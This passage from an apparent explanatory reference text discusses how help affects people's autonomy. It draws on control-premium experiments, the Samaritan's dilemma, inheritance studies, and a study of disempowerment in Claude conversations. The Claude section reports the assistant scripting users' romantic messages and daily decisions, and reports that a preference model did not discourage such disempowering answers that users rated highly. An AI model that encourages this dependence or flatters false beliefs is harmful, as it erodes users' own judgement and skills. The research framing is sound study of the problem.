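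A much stronger agent usually offers a bigger improvement than that. In an earlier example, a call from the parent raised the daughter's chance of getting into the admired firm from one in ten to certainty, a gain of 90 percentage points. The average participant would have given up between 3 and 6 points to keep control. A career matters far more than a $20 bet, and the daughter may also value control over it far more. But someone who valued control only as much as these students did would let the parent make the call.

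People also varied widely around these averages. Of the 83 participants who had the opportunity, 26 gave up expected winnings at least once to bet on themselves. Fifteen people did the reverse, betting on a partner they thought was less likely than they were to be right. Owens and colleagues could work out the price that 69 people consistently put on control. By their more cautious method, 45 of them would pay nothing for control, 18 would pay to have it and 6 would pay to avoid it. A parent who left every child the same amount of slack would therefore give some children less than they wanted and others more.

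One possible explanation is that people know more about themselves than about a stranger, and dislike betting when they are unsure of the odds. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants their partner's estimate of the chance of answering correctly. They gave others that estimate, the partner's score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. In the group with the most information, the gap across all choices fell to only 0.4 points, but the average amount that individuals would give up was the highest of the three groups, at nearly 8 points. A few people who repeatedly bet on their partners account for much of the difference between these two measures, and they could affect the result this much because each group had fewer than 35 people.

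Betting on yourself gives you influence over your winnings and also stops your partner from influencing them, so the choice between two quiz-takers doesn't show which of these a participant cared about. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Neri and Rommeswinkel, who found that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. Someone who only disliked interference might be just as happy to let a coin decide, whereas someone who wanted influence would not. The discontented speaker in the million-dollar case wants influence, while Pettit's slave wants to be free of his master's power.

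### Letting a machine choose

If people value deciding for its own sake, they should be reluctant to hand decisions to anyone, including a machine. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tested this in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate decisions to an AI agent and to a human agent. People used both agents less than they should have, even when they knew the agents performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

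Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people may avoid algorithms less because they distrust AI than because they generally prefer to make their own decisions. Their comparison is evidence against the idea that people particularly distrust machines. It is weaker evidence that people value autonomy, because people who doubted that *any* agent was better than they were would behave the same way.

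A little influence may be enough to overcome this reluctance. *Don't patronize me!* also cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly change the result. If that holds more widely, the daughter might resist a parent who chose the best career for her but accept help from one who let her pick between the best two, even though she would have only 1 bit of slack out of 10. So people's acceptance of help is weak evidence of how much it leaves them to decide.

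TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* reports an experiment suggesting that people do not prefer a helper that values outcomes exactly as they do. Participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to use one that picked the lottery with the highest average winnings. Markedly fewer would use one designed to choose as they would, based on their earlier choices, while avoiding obvious mistakes. Participants were also quicker to abandon this second algorithm after a lottery that paid nothing. The researchers could rule out dissatisfaction with its choices as the main reason.

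Perhaps the participants preferred a rule they could understand, which would support Yudkowsky's idea that help should come through simple and stable rules. But they may also have thought their earlier choices were poor and wanted a better judge of lotteries rather than a machine that would repeat those choices.

When a person and a machine steer together, better performance may not give the person a stronger sense of control. In the Lunar Lander experiment by Du and colleagues, the empowering copilot nearly doubled the rate of successful landings, but the rise in players' ratings of their own control could have been due to chance.

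### Why a promise of rescue can reduce effort

Yudkowsky's worry that people will stop trying if they can count on help resembles the *Samaritan's dilemma*, a problem that the economist James Buchanan described and named in the 1970s. The table gives an example constructed for this reference. The first number in each cell is the parent's utility and the second is the daughter's.

| | Daughter works | Daughter is idle |
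|---|---|---|
| Parent helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Parent doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parent is better off helping whether the daughter works or not. If the daughter realises this, she will be idle, because idleness with help is worth 4 to her and work with help only 3. The parent then gets 3 instead of 4. Without help, the daughter would have worked, because work would be worth 2 to her and idleness only 1.

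The parent could threaten to help only if she works. If she believed the threat, she would work, since she would get 3 instead of 1. But if she stayed idle, carrying out the threat would reduce the parent's utility from 3 to 1, so she has good reason to think the parent would help her anyway.

What she does depends on how likely she thinks help is. Call that probability q. Then

value of working = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

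value of being idle = 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

so she works if q is less than one half. Her belief can do the damage even if it is false. If she counts on a rescue that never comes, she will be idle and get nothing for it. If she doesn't expect the rescue, she will work even though her parent would have saved her.

This tempts the parent to pretend that no help is coming, but each time the child notices a rescue, she will think the next one more likely. Yudkowsky remarked that pretending hadn't worked very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, both former heads of the American central bank. He was presumably thinking of banks that took risks because they expected the government to save them. He also considered changing people so that they wouldn't relax when they expected help, but he generally preferred to try changing their surroundings first.

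The dilemma arises only because the parent and daughter disagree about effort. They both want her to do well, but she would rather not work for it. If she enjoyed her work enough that working with help was worth 5 to her, she would work no matter how sure she was of being rescued. This may be why some children with trust funds do well. Yudkowsky thought that both genes and environment affected which of them did well.

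### Gifts that don't depend on failure

The trust fund in Yudkowsky's example pays the child whether or not they fail, so it isn't really a promise of rescue. Like the AI's flat gift of a million dollars, it leaves the child's results depending on their choices as much as before. But a rich person has less use for another dollar, so a flat gift reduces the need to work, even though it doesn't reduce the reward for working as the top-up helper does. A helper could therefore weaken your motivation to choose well even if your future still depended entirely on your choices.

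Inheritances provide some evidence about flat gifts. In 1993, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found in American tax records that people who received large inheritances were more likely to stop working than people who received small ones. This doesn't prove that the money caused them to stop. Many heirs know for years that they will inherit and can plan around it, and families that leave a lot of money may differ from others in ways that affect how much their children work.

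Lotteries avoid much of this problem, because luck decides who wins among people who bought the same tickets. In a 2017 study of Swedish lottery players, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners earned modestly less afterwards. So a windfall seems to weaken the motivation to work without eliminating it, at least among adults who already have jobs and work habits. A child who has always known about a trust fund could be affected more.

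Heirs and lottery winners have no helper who watches what they do and compensates for it. If a lottery winner invests the prize badly, nobody replaces the money. These studies are therefore evidence about having more money, and much weaker evidence about living beside an agent that would make sure everything turned out well.

### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically your own, or acting in ways that don't fit your values.

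The researchers usually couldn't tell what a user's values were, so they mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. For example, they rated a conversation as having severe potential for distorted action if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting following Claude's advice.

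| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

These rates are low, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also varied by topic, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

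In the conversations that raised concerns about action, the most common pattern was complete scripting. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, appeared to send its words with little or no change, and came back to ask what to say next. Sometimes Claude told them how many hours to wait before replying. Most users accepted what Claude gave them, though they resisted advice about actions more often than they resisted moral judgements. Some who sent Claude's messages regretted it afterwards and felt the words weren't theirs.

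The figures are approximate. Two of the four researchers listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the team used Claude models to rate the conversations. More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a model's "moderate" counted as agreeing with a person's "severe". The researchers also considered each conversation separately, so they probably missed people who regretted something later and never told Claude.

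Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment above average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

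Companies often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will like, then use it to reward an assistant during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to pick the best. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the preference model didn't reliably discourage them.

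The ratings seem to conflict with the experiments in which people paid to keep control. One difference is that a quiz participant could keep control by choosing one bet instead of another, whereas someone who keeps control of a difficult message has to write it. People may value having the final say and still be glad to avoid the work. The people who ask Claude to script their lives are also a small, self-selected group, and they may be more like the participants who paid to *avoid* control. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, as well as a preference for short-term satisfaction.

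### Dependence and its causes

Some users relied on Claude for almost everything. They asked it about medical, legal and family matters, and also asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some became distressed at the thought of reaching a message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the person's other sources of support had collapsed.

This could be the loss of effort that Yudkowsky predicted. But people who already struggle to make decisions may also be more likely to ask for help, and a single conversation can't show which came first. Dependence was more common alongside other signs of risk, which fits either explanation.

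Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, signs of potential disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear. These signs also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. The people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. New Claude models came out shortly before the rise, but it happened over several months, which suggests that they weren't the only cause.

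Even Claude's most dependent users had slack in Yudkowsky's sense. Claude could write a message, but the user decided whether to send it, and Claude didn't control the other person's reply. By contrast, the daughter whose parent leaves no slack would get the best career even if she ignored all advice.

The definition of situational disempowerment doesn't include slack. Sharma and colleagues say that a prisoner with very little freedom can still be empowered in their sense, as long as he understands his situation and acts on his own values. If the parent secretly arranges the daughter's job, she is disempowered because she has a false belief about why the firm hired her. Telling her the truth would correct that belief, but she would still have no influence over whether she gets the job. A low rate of disempowerment among Claude's users is therefore compatible with any amount of slack.

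### Losing the skill to use slack

A person who lets others do something for long enough may lose the ability to do it. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

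*Autonomy by Design*, which examines AI support in medicine, finance and education, similarly separates two abilities that a person needs within a field, making informed judgements and forming their own values about the work. If an assistant produces all the daughter's technical drawings, she may become slower at drawing but still know exactly what she wants to build. If it also tells her which designs are good, she may stop developing her own taste, and then she will have less to contribute even when a decision is left to her.

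In the example with 1,024 careers, the daughter had 4 bits of skill and 4 bits of slack, and she got the best career, worth 10 bits. Suppose that after years of help her skill falls to 2 bits. With the same slack, she can now guarantee only 8 bits, or one of the best four careers. The parent can restore the total to 10 by reducing her slack to 2 bits. But then she has fewer decisions to practise on, and if her skill falls to 1 bit as a result, the parent has the same reason to reduce her slack again.

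This could continue until she had no skill or slack left. After each reduction she would be back in the best career, so a parent who looked only at her results would think the help was working. To let her practise, the parent would have to leave her more slack than she could yet use well, and accept that she might do worse for a while.
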